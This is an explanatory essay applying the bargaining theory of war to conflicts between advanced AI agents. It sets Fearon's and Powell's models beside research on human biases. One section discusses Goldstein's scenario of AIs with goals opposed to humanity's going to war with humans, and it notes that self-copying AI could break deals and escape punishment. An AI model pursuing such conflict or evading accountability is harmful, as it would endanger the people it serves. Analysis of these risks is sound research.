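# Does the bargaining theory of war fit advanced AI agents better than it fits humans?

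## What the bargaining theory of war says and assumes

The bargaining theory of war, developed in political science and economics, treats war as a failure to reach or keep a deal that both sides would have preferred to fighting. It uses game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, traces the approach back at least to Thomas Schelling, who wrote in 1960 that most conflicts are essentially bargaining situations. Political scientists use the theory mainly to explain civil wars and wars between states.

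The simplest models in the bargaining theory of war have two parties, something to divide between them, and a costly way to settle the matter by force. Because these models don't include armies or governments, researchers who study advanced AI have been able to use them to think about conflict between AI agents, meaning AI systems that pursue goals with little supervision. Some writers expect such agents to fit the theory better than people and states do, while others expect them to depart from it in new ways.

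### The puzzle and the bargaining range

Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, set out the puzzle behind the theory. Because war is destructive, both sides would have done better to agree beforehand on whatever settlement it ends in and keep what the fighting used up. They might fail to do so because their leaders are irrational, or because the leaders enjoy the gains of war while soldiers and citizens suffer the harm. Fearon set both explanations aside and asked whether rational leaders who take all the harm and expense of war into account could still end up fighting.

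He found that the usual explanations for war don't explain why the two sides failed to strike a bargain and avoid the losses of fighting. No world government stops states from attacking each other, and a state can expect to gain more from a war than it loses, but these facts explain only why a state might want what a war could win.

To see why such a bargain exists, suppose A and B dispute a stake of size 1. If they fight, A wins with probability p, and the winner takes the whole stake. A loses cA and B loses cB by fighting, whoever wins. Fighting is then worth p − cA to A and 1 − p − cB to B. A therefore prefers any share larger than p − cA to war, and B prefers peace as long as A's share is below p + cB. Both sides prefer any division between those two points to fighting, and the interval [p − cA, p + cB] is called the bargaining range.

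The width of the range is cA + cB, the total cost of the war, and does not depend on p. A weak party gets a worse deal than a strong one, but there is still a deal it prefers to fighting. The costs measure the harm of war relative to how much each party values the stake, so a party that cares little about the issue has a high cost even if it expects few casualties.

This report uses one numerical example from here on. The stake is 100, A wins with probability 0.6, and war costs A 10 and B 15. Fighting is worth 60 − 10 = 50 to A and 40 − 15 = 25 to B. Any peaceful split that gives A between 50 and 75 therefore leaves both sides at least as well off as fighting.

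Where in that range the parties settle depends on how they bargain. Suppose A makes one offer that B can only accept or answer with war. If A knows all the numbers, it asks for 75 and leaves B 25, just enough to keep B from fighting, so B accepts. In Fearon's model, with full information and a single round of bargaining, the parties always divide the stake peacefully, however lopsided the division.

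### How private information causes war

Now suppose that war would cost B either 5 or 25, and only B knows which. This is private information, which one side has about its own strength or willingness to fight and the other side lacks. A low-cost B expects 40 − 5 = 35 from fighting, and a high-cost B expects 40 − 25 = 15.

A has two offers worth considering. It can give B 35, which either type accepts, or 15, which only the high-cost type accepts. With anything in between, the low-cost type still fights and the high-cost type gets more than it needs to accept. If B has a 0.6 probability of being the high-cost type, the offers compare as follows.

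| A's offer to B | If B's cost is 25 | If B's cost is 5 | A's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 | B accepts, A keeps 65 | B accepts, A keeps 65 | 65 |
| 15 | B accepts, A keeps 85 | B fights, war is worth 50 to A | 0.6 × 85 + 0.4 × 50 = 71 |

So A offers 15, and war follows 40% of the time. More generally, if h is the probability that B has the high cost, A does better on average with the low offer when 85h + 50(1 − h) is greater than 65, or when h is greater than 3/7.

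A rationally passes up an offer that it knows would guarantee peace, because the gamble gives it a higher expected payoff. The gamble raises A's expected payoff by 6 but lowers B's by 12, from 35 to 23, and the net loss of 6 is the expected waste of war. Powell calls A's choice a risk-return trade-off. Fearon proved a version for a continuous range of possible costs, in which A's best demand always carries some risk of war if A's own cost of fighting is small enough. In the example, the gamble no longer benefits A on average once its cost of war exceeds 25.

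A cannot learn which type B is by asking, because a high-cost B that passes for a low-cost one gets 35 instead of 15, so both types would give the same answer. Fearon shows that if announcements cost nothing, and A does not choose its demand at random, then adding them to the game changes neither A's demand nor the risk of war. He therefore insists that private information is only half of the explanation, and that the other half is the incentive to misrepresent it.

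His example is July 1914, when the Russian foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. The warning had little effect in Berlin, where the foreign secretary had written three days earlier that some bluster from St. Petersburg was to be expected. The Germans knew that Russia would want to sound resolute whether or not it meant to fight.

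A state can show its determination better through costly signals than through talk. It can mobilize troops, sign an alliance or stake its reputation on a threat, and the signal carries information if a less determined state would have been unwilling to send it. But many of the actions that separate the determined from the bluffers do so because they create a real danger of war, and a rational party may take that risk on purpose.

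Hidden strength makes for an even harder problem than hidden costs. Jackson and Morelli (2009), in *The Reasons for Wars*, describe a country that is either strong, and wins a war with probability 3/4, or weak, and wins with probability 1/4. Its rival considers the two equally likely. Put the stake at 100 and let war cost each side 5. A strong country will not accept less than 70. Since a weak country can pose as a strong one, any arrangement that always keeps the peace has to give the weak one 70 too, which leaves the rival at most 30. By fighting, the rival expects 50 − 5 = 45. In the earlier example A passed up a safe offer out of greed, so to speak. Here no safe offer exists that the rival would be willing to make, even though each type, if the rival could recognize it, would have a perfectly good bargaining range. (With equal costs on both sides, the difficulty goes away once war costs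 each of them 12.5 or more.)

Jackson and Morelli point out that the problem would disappear if the strong country could demonstrate its strength, and they suggest this as a reason for military parades and public nuclear tests. But revealing an advantage can destroy it. In 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain that they could beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff gave his side a 50 percent chance if it attacked at once. In Fearon's reading, Japan could not correct the Russian estimate because mere claims about the quality of its forces would not have convinced anyone, and explaining how it planned to win would have made winning less likely.

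In the table, A makes the same offer whether B's cost is 5 or 25, so whether war follows depends only on the draw of B's type, which A cannot see. Gartzke argued in *War Is in the Error Term* (1999) that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, so explaining why one particular crisis ended in war is like explaining why a coin came up heads. This seems right for the informational models. We can use them to identify dangerous situations, but not to predict which of those will end in fighting.

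### How a commitment problem causes war

War can also happen when nobody is hiding anything. In a commitment problem, a deal that both sides want fails because one of them would later gain by breaking it.

In a longer version of the running example, A and B divide a stake of 100 in each of four periods. The winner of a war in any period gets everything from then on, and the war has a one-time cost of 10 for A and 15 for B. A's chance of winning is 0.6 in the first period and 0.2 in every later period. Both sides know all of this from the start.

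At the start of the second period, 300 is left to divide. B could fight for it and expect 0.8 × 300 − 15 = 225, so B will let A have at most 75 from then on. In the first period, B can give A at most the whole 100. Peace is therefore worth at most 175 to A, whereas fighting at once is worth 0.6 × 400 − 10 = 230, so A attacks.

Both sides know that this war is wasteful. Fighting in the first period is worth 0.4 × 400 − 15 = 145 to B. If A took 60 in every period, A would end up with 240 and B with 160, and both would be better off than if they fought. But by the second period B would be stronger, and fighting would be worth 225 to it, while the agreement would give it only 120 of the remaining 300. Both sides can foresee this, and B would gladly commit in advance to keeping the agreement if it could.

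Neither side has to be greedy, deceitful or suspicious for this to happen. Fearon stresses that the declining side attacks because it fears the peace it will have to accept once its rival has grown stronger, not because it fears a later attack. He takes this to be the logic behind preventive war. In his version the game never ends, and the parties discount each later period by a factor δ, a number below 1. If the rising side's chance of winning goes from p1 to p2, the declining side attacks when δp2 − p1 > c(1 − δ)², where c is the declining side's cost of war. With δ at 0.9, the right-hand side is a hundredth of c, so a patient party will fight over quite a small shift. It gives more weight to the endless series of worse deals than to the one-time cost of war.

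Powell found more generally that bargaining breaks down when power shifts so much and so suddenly that the change from one period to the next exceeds the bargaining surplus. The surplus is what remains after each side gets what it could win by fighting. In the four-period example it is 400 − 230 − 145 = 25, which is again the total cost of the war. The amount B can secure by force rises from 145 in the first period to 225 in the second. That shift of 80 is far more than 25, so there is a war. If A's chance of winning had fallen only to 0.4, B could have credibly left A as much as 235 in total, and peace would have been possible.

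Powell also showed that this condition covers two other cases that Fearon had treated separately. One is the advantage of striking first. Suppose that in the one-period example A wins with probability 0.75 if it attacks and 0.45 if it waits for B to attack. A now needs at least 75 − 10 = 65 not to attack, and B needs 55 − 15 = 40. Together they need 105, but only 100 is available. There are still divisions that both sides prefer to war, but under any of them at least one side does better by attacking without warning. A side that keeps negotiating gives the other the chance to strike first, which amounts to a shift in power.

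The other case is a dispute over something that is itself a source of strength, such as a mountain pass. In 1939 Finland refused to cede some tiny islands that Stalin apparently thought necessary for the defense of Leningrad. According to Fearon, an important reason was that the Finns expected him to use the islands to press for more. Such disputes are dangerous when a concession would change the military balance all at once, but they need not end in war if one side can hand over the territory in small enough pieces.

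The two mechanisms should produce wars that end differently. Fighting reveals how strong each side is, so a war that began over private information can end once the parties have learned enough to agree, provided they can trust the agreement. Jackson and Morelli expect a war that began because the parties could not rely on each other's promises to continue until one side wins or the losses become unbearable.

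### Indivisible stakes

Fearon also considered a third explanation, that some issues cannot be divided, but he found it less convincing. Only one prince can sit on a throne, for example, and if the only possible divisions are 100–0 and 0–100, neither falls in the bargaining range between 50 and 75. But Fearon argued that parties can nearly always add money or concessions on other issues, as when the United States bought Louisiana and Alaska. They can also use a lottery, as Mafia families have done to allocate construction contracts.

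Powell went further, arguing that even when the stake is indivisible, there is a peaceful solution that both sides prefer to war. Suppose A and B draw lots for the throne, with a 0.6 chance for A. The draw is worth 60 to A and 40 to B, while a war with the same odds is worth 50 to A and 25 to B. But the loser may have no reason to honor the result. If A loses the draw, it has nothing, and it can still start a war worth 50. On this view an indivisible stake is a commitment problem, so the theory has two basic explanations of war, not the three it seemed to have. The argument seems sound for two parties who agree on the odds, and it makes peace between them depend on whether their promises can bind.

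### What the theory assumes

Fearon wanted to explain clearly how ideally rational parties could end up at war, so that one could then say how much irrationality or domestic politics adds. He did not claim that leaders match his model. His approach makes the idealizations easy to find, because each one supports a specific step in the derivations above.

We can put a single number, such as 50, on A's prospects in a war only if A has consistent preferences. A must be an expected-utility maximizer, an agent whose choices can be described as maximizing the probability-weighted value of outcomes. If A would accept 55 when the proposal mentions what A keeps but refuse 55 when it mentions what A gives up, the bargaining range has no fixed starting point. The requirement is weaker than it sounds in one respect, because it allows for many kinds of payoff. Jackson and Morelli count an action as rational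 if it gives the agent the highest expected payoff given its beliefs, and the payoff may consist of glory or religious conversions as well as land. They warn that one could then excuse any act by inventing a payoff to match. The theory also assumes that the parties do not enjoy fighting for its own sake, since a party that does may have no net loss from war to avoid by settling.

Fearon also assumes that neither side has a strong taste for gambling, because a side that does might turn down a sure 60 for a 60% chance of 100.

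The theory also assumes that A and B are unitary actors, meaning that each makes decisions as a single mind with one set of preferences. Fearon concedes in a footnote that "rational unitary-actor explanations" would have been the more accurate label for his subject. States are not unitary actors. A leader may gain glory from a war and escape its costs, in which case cB should be the leader's cost rather than the country's. Jackson and Morelli add that a group of perfectly rational people can vote in circles, preferring one settlement to a second, the second to a third, and the third to the first. Such a group would probably go on to reject any settlement it was offered.

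In every calculation so far, A and B agreed about p, or at least about how likely each possibility was. Suppose instead that A believes it will win with probability 0.6, while B believes that B will win with probability 0.7. A holds out for 50 and B for 70 − 15 = 55, and no division of 100 satisfies both. Fearon does not count such overconfidence as a rationalist explanation of war, though it is an obvious explanation. He follows the economist John Harsanyi, who argued that two rational agents with the same information should reach the same estimate. If their estimates differ, one must know something the other does not, and each should treat the other's confidence as evidence. By this severe standard, two analysts who study the same facts and disagree because war is complicated are not fully rational. The standard also requires the parties to share an understanding of the game itself: who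 can move when, what each side loses by each move, and which possibilities are realistic.

Finally, the models assume equilibrium reasoning, in which each side correctly anticipates what the other will do and plays its best response. When the game has several steps, this requires backward induction, which means solving the game from its last move to its first on the assumption of best play at every later step. In the private-information example, A offers 15 because it has worked out which type of B will accept. If B is proud and refuses 15 even when fighting is worth no more than that, war happens more than 40% of the time. Failures of equilibrium reasoning can also prevent war. In the four-period example, A attacks only because it reasons ahead. A short-sighted A that looked only at the current period would see that 60 beats the 50 it could get by fighting, take the 60, and keep the peace.

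## The argument that AI agents fit the theory better

People and states break several of these assumptions. Leaders overrate their armies, and governments contain factions that want different things. Anyone who expects advanced AI agents to be more consistent and less divided can therefore argue as follows:

- Premise: The bargaining theory of war misdescribes human wars mainly because people are biased and states are not unitary actors.
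- Premise: Advanced AI agents will be less biased than people and less divided than states.
- Conclusion: The theory will describe conflicts between advanced AI agents better than it describes human wars.

Fearon offers some support for the claim about humans. If leaders disagreed about their relative strength because each had military secrets, a rival's refusal to back down should make a rational leader less confident of winning. Fearon knew of no clear case of a leader reasoning this way during a crisis, although leaders often revise their view of how willing the other side is to fight. He thought the limits of human reasoning might cause more disagreements about strength than private information does.

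But the theory requires the parties not only to be unbiased and undivided, but also to agree about the odds, understand the game in the same way, and anticipate each other's choices. An AI agent could have consistent preferences and a single mind and still fail at any of these, so the argument depends heavily on the word "mainly".

### Why AI agents might coordinate more cheaply

The best argument for the premise about AI agents starts from the difficulty of coordination. Large companies lose much effort to shirking, monitoring and infighting because their members want different things and cannot enforce a promise to stop. Two AI agents might avoid this problem if each replaced its goals with an agreed compromise in a way the other could check. Alternatively, they could jointly build a successor that pursues the compromise and give it their resources. The nearest human equivalent is perhaps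 a marriage between two royal houses.

Another argument doesn't depend on any particular mechanism. AI designers can search a much wider range of possible minds than biological evolution has, and competition will favor minds that coordinate well.

Supporters of this view also expect AI agents to be better at handling principal-agent problems. These arise when someone who decides on behalf of others has interests of their own, like a leader who gains glory from a war without suffering its harms. An AI agent that cared only about some result in the world, and not about its own status or survival, would have less reason to betray those it acts for.

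Skeptics reply that an agent's goals may be so entangled with the rest of its neural network that nobody can isolate them, let alone average them with another agent's. Software that can copy itself anywhere may also be able to break a deal and escape punishment more easily than a person can. And agents that become better at detecting lies will presumably become better at lying too. These objections weaken the proposal to merge goals more than they weaken the general argument, but the general argument shows only that minds that coordinate easily are possible and would have an advantage. Such minds might not arrive before AI agents that can do serious damage.

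### What could still make rational AI agents fight

*When would AGIs engage in conflict?* (Clifton, 2022) treats artificial general intelligences (AIs with abilities as broad as a human's) as expected-utility maximizers. It lists six causes that could still lead them to an outcome that is worse for all of them than some other outcome.

| Cause | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Private information | The agents cannot or will not reveal it | A makes a low offer and B turns out to have a low cost of war |
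| Inability to commit | One agent would later gain by breaking the deal | A attacks before B grows stronger |
| Indivisible stake | The agents cannot divide it or draw lots for it | Two princes want one throne |
| Inefficient equilibrium | Each agent's choice is best given the other's, but both could do better together | Two hunters chase hares separately, though together they could catch a stag |
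| Miscoordination | The agents misjudge what the other will do | Two drivers race toward each other, each expecting the other to swerve |
| Fear of punishment for cooperating | An agent avoids every cooperative policy | It suspects that the other agent attacks those who offer to cooperate |

Clifton thinks private information, inability to commit and miscoordination explain every case apart from a few implausible ones.

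The argument that nothing is missing works by elimination. Suppose first that the agents have no secrets and are in a Nash equilibrium, which means that each agent's strategy is the best response to what the other actually does. Clifton relies here on a theorem about conditional commitments, which are binding policies that depend on what the other side has bound itself to do. Agents that can make such commitments and draw lots together can reach, in equilibrium, any efficient outcome that gives each of them more than it could secure alone. So if every equilibrium is wasteful, the agents must be unable either to make such commitments or to draw lots together. If they do have secrets, private information may be the cause of the waste. If a better equilibrium exists, they have settled on the wrong one. If the agents are not in equilibrium, either they aimed at an efficient outcome and missed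 it, or at least one of them was not aiming at one.

Clifton's main addition to Fearon's list is miscoordination. Fearon assumes that the parties find an efficient equilibrium whenever one exists, whereas Clifton assumes only that each agent does what is best given its beliefs, which may be wrong.

In the running example, suppose that A and B know all the numbers and would keep any deal, but each must lock in a demand before it sees the other's. A can ask for 70 or 55, and B can ask for 45 or 30. They fight if the demands add up to more than 100, and otherwise split anything left over equally. Asking for 70 is better for A if it thinks there is more than a 40% chance that B will ask for 30. Asking for 45 is better for B if it thinks there is more than a 40% chance that A will ask for 55. If each thinks the other is equally likely to ask for either amount, both make the larger demand and they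 go to war, even though both are rational, know all the numbers and would have kept a deal.

The taxonomy seems complete for two expected-utility maximizers, largely because each step of the argument divides the cases exhaustively. War over an indivisible stake belongs on its list of inefficient outcomes, although Clifton says in a footnote that such a war is not inefficient for the agents who fight it. Clifton defines an outcome as inefficient if there is another that all the agents prefer. If A wins a war for the throne in the running example, A ends up with 90 and B with −15. Giving A the throne without a war would have left them with 100 and 0. Both would have been better off, so the war was inefficient by Clifton's definition, even though B would never have agreed to that outcome beforehand.

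Jackson and Morelli's list is a harder test, because it adds two reasons for failed bargains to Fearon's three. One is that leaders may have different incentives from the people they represent. If two leaders both profit from a war, there may be no outcome that both prefer to it. By Clifton's definition, nothing has gone wrong between the leaders, because the citizens who bear the losses don't count as parties. The taxonomy therefore leaves out a cause that could matter a great deal when AI agents act on behalf of people.

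They also add that every possible agreement may have some coalition that would block it. Suppose three agents share 100, and any two of them can seize the whole amount. If each has a third, two of them can exclude the other and take 50 each. The excluded agent can then offer one of them 60 and keep 40, and the cycle can continue without end. Nash equilibrium doesn't rule this out, because it only requires that no agent can gain by changing its strategy alone. Clifton could classify the case as an inability to commit, but that label would hide a difficulty that two-party models don't have.

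### Doubts about the rational model

Clifton's taxonomy applies only to expected-utility maximizers, and some researchers who use the theory doubt that real systems will maximize expected utility. A system that depends on human decisions, or one trained by evolutionary methods, may follow a messy set of rules of thumb that is hard to describe with a utility function.

*A high-level model of AI bargaining* (DiGiovanni, 2026) doesn't require agents to maximize expected utility or to play a Nash equilibrium. It models two agents that choose procedures for deciding what to demand and what to do if bargaining fails. It still assumes that the agents have no private information and that their commitments are fully credible. DiGiovanni claims only that the model can leave open whether AI agents will maximize expected utility, not that they will fail to do so.

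His case against equilibrium is stronger. In a follow-up, *Taboo "equilibrium"*, DiGiovanni considers the objection that capable agents will learn to predict each other. Suppose Alice studies Bob's past decisions. Bob based them on what he then believed about other agents, perhaps with much less at stake, and he has revised those beliefs since. Alice's evidence therefore doesn't determine what she should expect him to do in the current dispute. She could imagine herself in Bob's place, but this works only if Bob reasons much as she does, and there may be several kinds of rational agent that can each predict only their own kind. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* also notes that even arbitrarily capable agents might have different prior beliefs or use different shortcuts when their computing power is limited.

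This weakens the argument for a better fit, because the theory assumes that each side can anticipate the other, and an agent could be free of every familiar human bias and still lack that ability. It doesn't show that AI agents would fit worse than people, since, as DiGiovanni points out, humans routinely depart from equilibrium even in games with few strategies. AI agents may have no advantage in anticipating the other side, especially if they can choose among far more complicated commitments than people can.

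### Three meanings of "fit"

The claim that the theory fits AI agents may mean that its assumptions are true of the agents, that it predicts when they will fight, or that they keep the peace. Even if the assumptions are true, it does not follow that the predictions are accurate or that the agents keep the peace.

Even if both parties are perfectly rational, the theory may not predict accurately whether they will fight, because private information can leave the outbreak of a particular war to chance, as Gartzke argued in *War Is in the Error Term*. Fearon accepts the related criticism that secrets and the lack of a world government to enforce promises can't alone explain why one dispute ends in war and another doesn't, since both are always present among states. We also need to know, for example, how quickly power is shifting.

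Miscoordination makes prediction even harder. In the example with locked-in demands, A changes its demand when its estimate of the chance that B will ask for 30 rises from 39% to 41%, and the definition of rationality doesn't determine which estimate A will have. An observer who could look inside both agents might predict their behavior better than anyone predicts the behavior of states, but the advantage would come from that access, which would help even if the agents were irrational.

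True assumptions don't guarantee peace either. In the four-period example, where A will soon be weaker, both sides satisfy every assumption and fight, as the theory predicts. Rational parties can also create the conditions for war themselves. In the models of *Strategic Uncertainty As a Cause of War*, two states begin with no private information and invest in their armed forces before they bargain. Each has an incentive to keep the other uncertain about exactly how strong it has become, even though this creates a risk of war.

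Some experimental evidence suggests that better calculation does not always produce more agreement. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2026) compared 216 people, several leading language models and Bayesian agents, which are programs that use probability theory to update their beliefs, in the same bargaining games. The Bayesian agents earned the most, but they made aggressive proposals that the other players often rejected. People and language models earned similar amounts. The Bayesian agents' behavior resembles A's decision to risk war for a better deal, though this is only an analogy, because a rejected trade does far less harm than a war.

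The hope that AI agents will coordinate easily is mostly a hope that they will avoid war. It depends on new abilities, such as merging goals or inspecting each other, that would remove the conditions under which the theory predicts war. An agent could be perfectly rational without any of these abilities. Clifton thinks early AGIs might be able to start destructive conflicts before they can examine their opponents or design trustworthy successors. If so, they might be little better than humans at solving information and commitment problems.

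### War between AI and humanity

Goldstein (2025), in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, applies the theory to conflict between AIs and humanity. He considers AIs that have goals that conflict with humanity's, can reason strategically, and are about as powerful as humans. Power must be roughly balanced because a vastly stronger side would have no more reason to bargain than a person has with ants. He assumes that both sides "by and large act rationally" and leaves out the motives of particular leaders and special interests because he thinks nobody can forecast them. The AI side could be a single system, a swarm of copies or a government of different AIs, since he expects the structure of the game to matter more than the structure of the players.

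Goldstein calls this a worst-case analysis because it suggests that war could happen even if both sides play their best strategies. The label is a little misleading, because leaving out human folly removes many causes of war but also mistakes that keep the peace, such as failing to see that a rival will soon be stronger.

Goldstein expects war to come from disagreement about who would win, from rapid growth in AI capabilities, and from a lack of focal points. Focal points are obvious stopping places that let enemies limit a war without an explicit agreement, such as rivers or the line between soldiers and civilians in human wars. AIs may have no territory or civilians of their own. Goldstein treats missing focal points as a commitment problem, but in his example each side gets 0.4 if both limit the war and only 0.3 if it alone escalates, so neither would want to break an agreement to limit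 it. Each side escalates only if it thinks the other is more likely than not to do so. In Clifton's terms, the danger is miscoordination or an inefficient equilibrium.

Goldstein's account of disagreement also fits poorly with the assumption of rationality. He expects AIs and humans to analyze the same data differently, and he thinks some people will be so sure that AIs are docile tools that they will put humanity's chance of victory at 100%. Fearon borrows a strict standard from Harsanyi, under which rational parties with the same information would not disagree in either of these ways. Two AI agents with similar training might not do so either, so the risk of war between them could be quite different even if Goldstein is right about war between AI and humanity.

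## How well the theory explains human wars

The argument that the bargaining theory fits AI agents better than humans depends on the claim that it misdescribes human wars mainly because people are biased and states are internally divided. Studies of human wars support part of this claim, but they also point to a weakness in the theory that is unrelated to human failings.

### What the theory gets right

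*Paradigm Shift* (Lake and Wan, 2025) describes the bargaining theory as the standard view in political science, where textbooks now teach it in place of the older idea that states fight because the gains from victory outweigh the losses from fighting. Part of the theory's appeal is that it can explain why war is rare. Researchers used to study mostly the wars that happened. Once they also counted the pairs of states that could have fought, they found that most never did, including some with real conflicts of interest. The theory's explanation is that both sides nearly always have a settlement they prefer to war.

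The rarity of war is weak evidence for the theory, though, because anyone who thinks war is destructive would expect war to be rare. Gartzke notes in *War Is in the Error Term* that most countries seldom fight each other because they have too little to fight about or too much to lose, an explanation that doesn't require a theory of bargaining.

Patterns that depend on information or on promises are better evidence. Democracies have had motives to fight each other but have not fought. According to Lake and Wan, the theory explains this because democratic politics is transparent, which leaves a rival less to guess about. They also list Reiter (2009) and Weisiger (2013) among the scholars who use the theory to study how wars end. If private information or a commitment problem started a war, the war should end when that problem goes away. According to Jackson and Morelli, many attempts to settle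 the Thirty Years' War failed because nobody could enforce a new distribution of power. The peace of 1648 held partly because it separated some of the territorial disputes from the religious ones.

Gartzke doubts that commitment problems cause many wars. Suppose A attacks B because B is about to grow stronger, and the attack cripples B. Now A is the side that can't credibly promise not to exploit its advantage, so the war has no obvious stopping point until one side is exhausted. The prospect of such a costly war should make both sides more willing to settle. In the four-period example, A attacks because the total cost of war, 25, is less than the 80 by which B's position is about to improve. If a fight to the finish cost the two sides more than 80, A would do better to accept its decline. Commitment problems should therefore cause few wars, though the wars they do cause should be bitter.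 Gartzke finds some support for this in civil wars, where promises are especially hard to enforce and more wars are fought to the finish.

### Overconfidence

Lake and Wan say that the major challenge to the theory comes from doubts about whether decision makers are rational. Much of the evidence concerns overconfidence, an unjustified belief in one's own strength or prospects. In Harvard Magazine's *Willing to War*, the political scientist Jonathan Renshon traces it to people's habits of exaggerating their strengths, overrating their control over events, and forming unrealistic views of what is likely to happen. One of his examples is the claim that the Iraq War would be a "cakewalk".

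Overconfidence violates the assumption that the two sides agree on the odds. In the running example, if A thinks it will win with probability a, and B thinks it will win with probability b, then A will accept no less than 100a − 10 and B no less than 100b − 15. Some division satisfies both as long as a + b is at most 1.25. The two sides can therefore be overconfident by a combined 25 percentage points before the bargaining range disappears, or by more if war costs more. Their errors would cancel out if B underestimated its chances by as much as A overestimated its own, but overconfidence is dangerous because it tends to make both sides overestimate their chances.

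*Hawkish Biases* (Kahneman and Renshon, 2009) describes a wargame that Johnson, McDermott and colleagues ran in 2006 with people from around Cambridge, Massachusetts, not all of them students. The players ranked themselves against the others before playing six rounds, and the researchers found a link between overconfidence and war. Harvard Magazine reports a negotiation exercise at Harvard Business School in which the group that had learned about overconfidence showed less of it and did much better, although attempts to remove biases have had only intermittent success. Players in a simulation risk very little, so these results are better evidence of how people bargain than of how often overconfidence starts real wars.

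A leader can also be too certain without being too optimistic. Schub, in *Are You Certain?*, calls this overprecision, which means treating information as more exact than it is. In the earlier case, B's cost of war is either 5 or 25, and A should make the low offer only if the chance that B has the high cost is above 3/7, or about 43%. If A puts the chance at 40% and then hears a worthless rumor that B's cost is high, it should ignore the rumor and make the safe offer of 35. If A instead takes the rumor for solid intelligence and raises its estimate to 90%, it offers 15, and war follows 60% of the time. Schub argues that overprecision is most common when the officials who run a state's diplomacy have no part in the assessment, and when leaders have no combat experience.

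### Hawkish biases and prospect theory

Hawkish biases are habits of mind that favor aggressive choices over conciliatory ones. In *Why Hawks Win*, Kahneman and Renshon (2007) argue that these biases predispose policymakers to believe hawkish advisers more than dovish ones. The political scientist Joshua Kertzer explains three of the biases in plain terms in the Harvard Gazette's *Would Russia have invaded if it wasn’t just one man making call?* (2022).

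Reactive devaluation is the tendency to think less of a proposal because the other side made it. The theory assumes that B accepts any offer worth more to it than war, but this bias can lead B to reject one. Suppose B expects 25 from war and marks down whatever A offers by a fifth. An offer of 30 then seems worth only 24, so B fights. If A knows about the markdown, it can offer a little over 31 and keep the peace, so the bias causes war only if A fails to anticipate it.

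The intentionality bias means that the more a harm hurts, the more likely people are to think someone did it on purpose. In Kertzer's example, we dismiss a stranger who brushes past us but suspect one who slams into us. This bias affects how A learns about B. If A mistakes B's accidents and defensive measures for hostile acts, it may conclude that B would break any agreement.

Kertzer also describes the tendency to take more risks when losing, like a gambler who doubles down. This is part of prospect theory, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979. In this theory, people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, often what they already have or think they deserve. Losses matter more to them than equal gains, and they tend to avoid risk when they stand to gain and seek it when they stand to lose.

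Under prospect theory, the value of war to each side depends on its reference point, whereas the bargaining model treats that value as fixed. Suppose, for illustration, that a gain of x counts for √x and a loss of x counts for 2√x, and that A held 80 before the crisis. If A wins the war, it has 90, a gain of 10. If it loses, it has −10, a loss of 90. Fighting is then worth 0.6√10 − 0.4 × 2√90, or about −5.7. A sure loss of 8 feels about as bad, so A will fight rather than accept less than 72. The table shows the same calculation for other reference points.

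| What each side counts as its own | Least A accepts | Least B accepts | Bargaining range for A's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reference point (the standard model) | 50 | 25 | 50 to 75 |
| A: 0, B: 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 to 100 |
| A: 80, B: 20 | 72 | 16 | 72 to 84 |
| A: 80, B: 50 | 72 | 37 | None |

The range disappears in the last row because the two sides' claims add up to more than the stake, so any settlement feels like a loss to at least one of them. This could easily happen when one state has held a territory long enough to think of it as its own and the other still wants it back.

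However, prospect theory makes peace easier when both sides see whatever they get as a gain. *Do Biases Favor Hawks?*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, cites Matthew Continetti's similar objection to Kahneman and Renshon, that many biases also favor doves. The post also raises the possibility that hawkish biases benefit those who have them, even if they are bad for the world. In an example from Jackson and Morelli, a bargainer may get a better offer if everyone knows they will get angry and walk away from a poor one. So it isn't obvious that removing every human bias would make war less likely, although overconfidence on both sides clearly makes it more likely.

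A single biased party can also draw a rational one into war. Jackson and Morelli point out that a rational leader who fears the opponent is mad may attack first, even if the opponent is sane.

### Do groups correct individual biases?

Biases might matter less in governments than in individuals, because leaders make many decisions with cabinets and advisers. *Hawkish Biases and Group Decision Making* (Kertzer and colleagues, 2022) tested this in three large experiments that compared decisions by individuals with decisions by small groups. The experiments covered reactive devaluation, the intentionality bias and risk-seeking in the face of losses. The groups differed in whether they had a hierarchy and in how diverse their members were.

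The groups were just as susceptible to these biases as individuals. Neither way of organizing the groups reduced the biases significantly, and diverse groups did about as well as homogeneous ones, with a slightly higher risk of dissent. Kertzer told the Harvard Gazette that groups may be even more willing than individuals to gamble when they are losing. The experiments took place online, with participants who weren't responsible for a country, but they are still good evidence that discussion alone doesn't make biases cancel out.

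In a later experiment, Wayne, Mukaigawara, Kertzer and colleagues (2025, *Diplomacy by Committee*) found that groups start with a higher estimate of an adversary's resolve than individuals do, but revise it less when they get new information. In the running example, the higher estimate would make war less likely, because A makes the safe offer of 35 when it expects B to be determined. The smaller revisions are more worrying, because costly signals work only if the other side learns from them.

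### Leaders who gain from wars their countries lose

The theory also fails when the people who choose war don't bear its costs. Suppose A's leader values the stake as the country does, bears none of A's cost of 10, and gains popularity worth 20 by fighting. War is worth 60 + 20 = 80 to the leader, while B will concede at most 75. So even if everyone involved is rational, the leader chooses war, and the two countries lose 25 between them.

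Fearon thought such cases very important in practice. Lake and Wan report that many scholars now explain apparently irrational wars this way, by looking at the incentives of leaders, the public, and the elites who advise them, any of whom may have sensible reasons to favor a war that looks like a mistake by the state.

Divisions within a side can also prevent an agreement even when no leader wants to prevent it. Jackson and Morelli see both the Israelis and the Palestinians as collections of factions with different aims, which may be unable to reach a stable agreement even if every faction is rational. They think this is a more useful way to understand the violence that resumed after the Oslo accords than blaming "fundamentalism", as people often did.

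Historians often know that a government made a choice that was bad for its country, but not whether its leaders misjudged the war or expected to gain from it themselves. It is therefore hard to say how much of the theory's failure comes from irrationality.

### The Iraq War as a test

*Two Cheers for Bargaining Theory* (Lake 2010) assesses the theory using the Iraq War of 2003. Lake credits the theory with drawing attention to the strategic interaction between the two governments, and he agrees that a commitment problem was central to the war. But he thinks the problem was insoluble for reasons outside the theory. The Bush administration already believed that Saddam Hussein was uniquely evil, and Saddam could not send accurate signals to several audiences at once.

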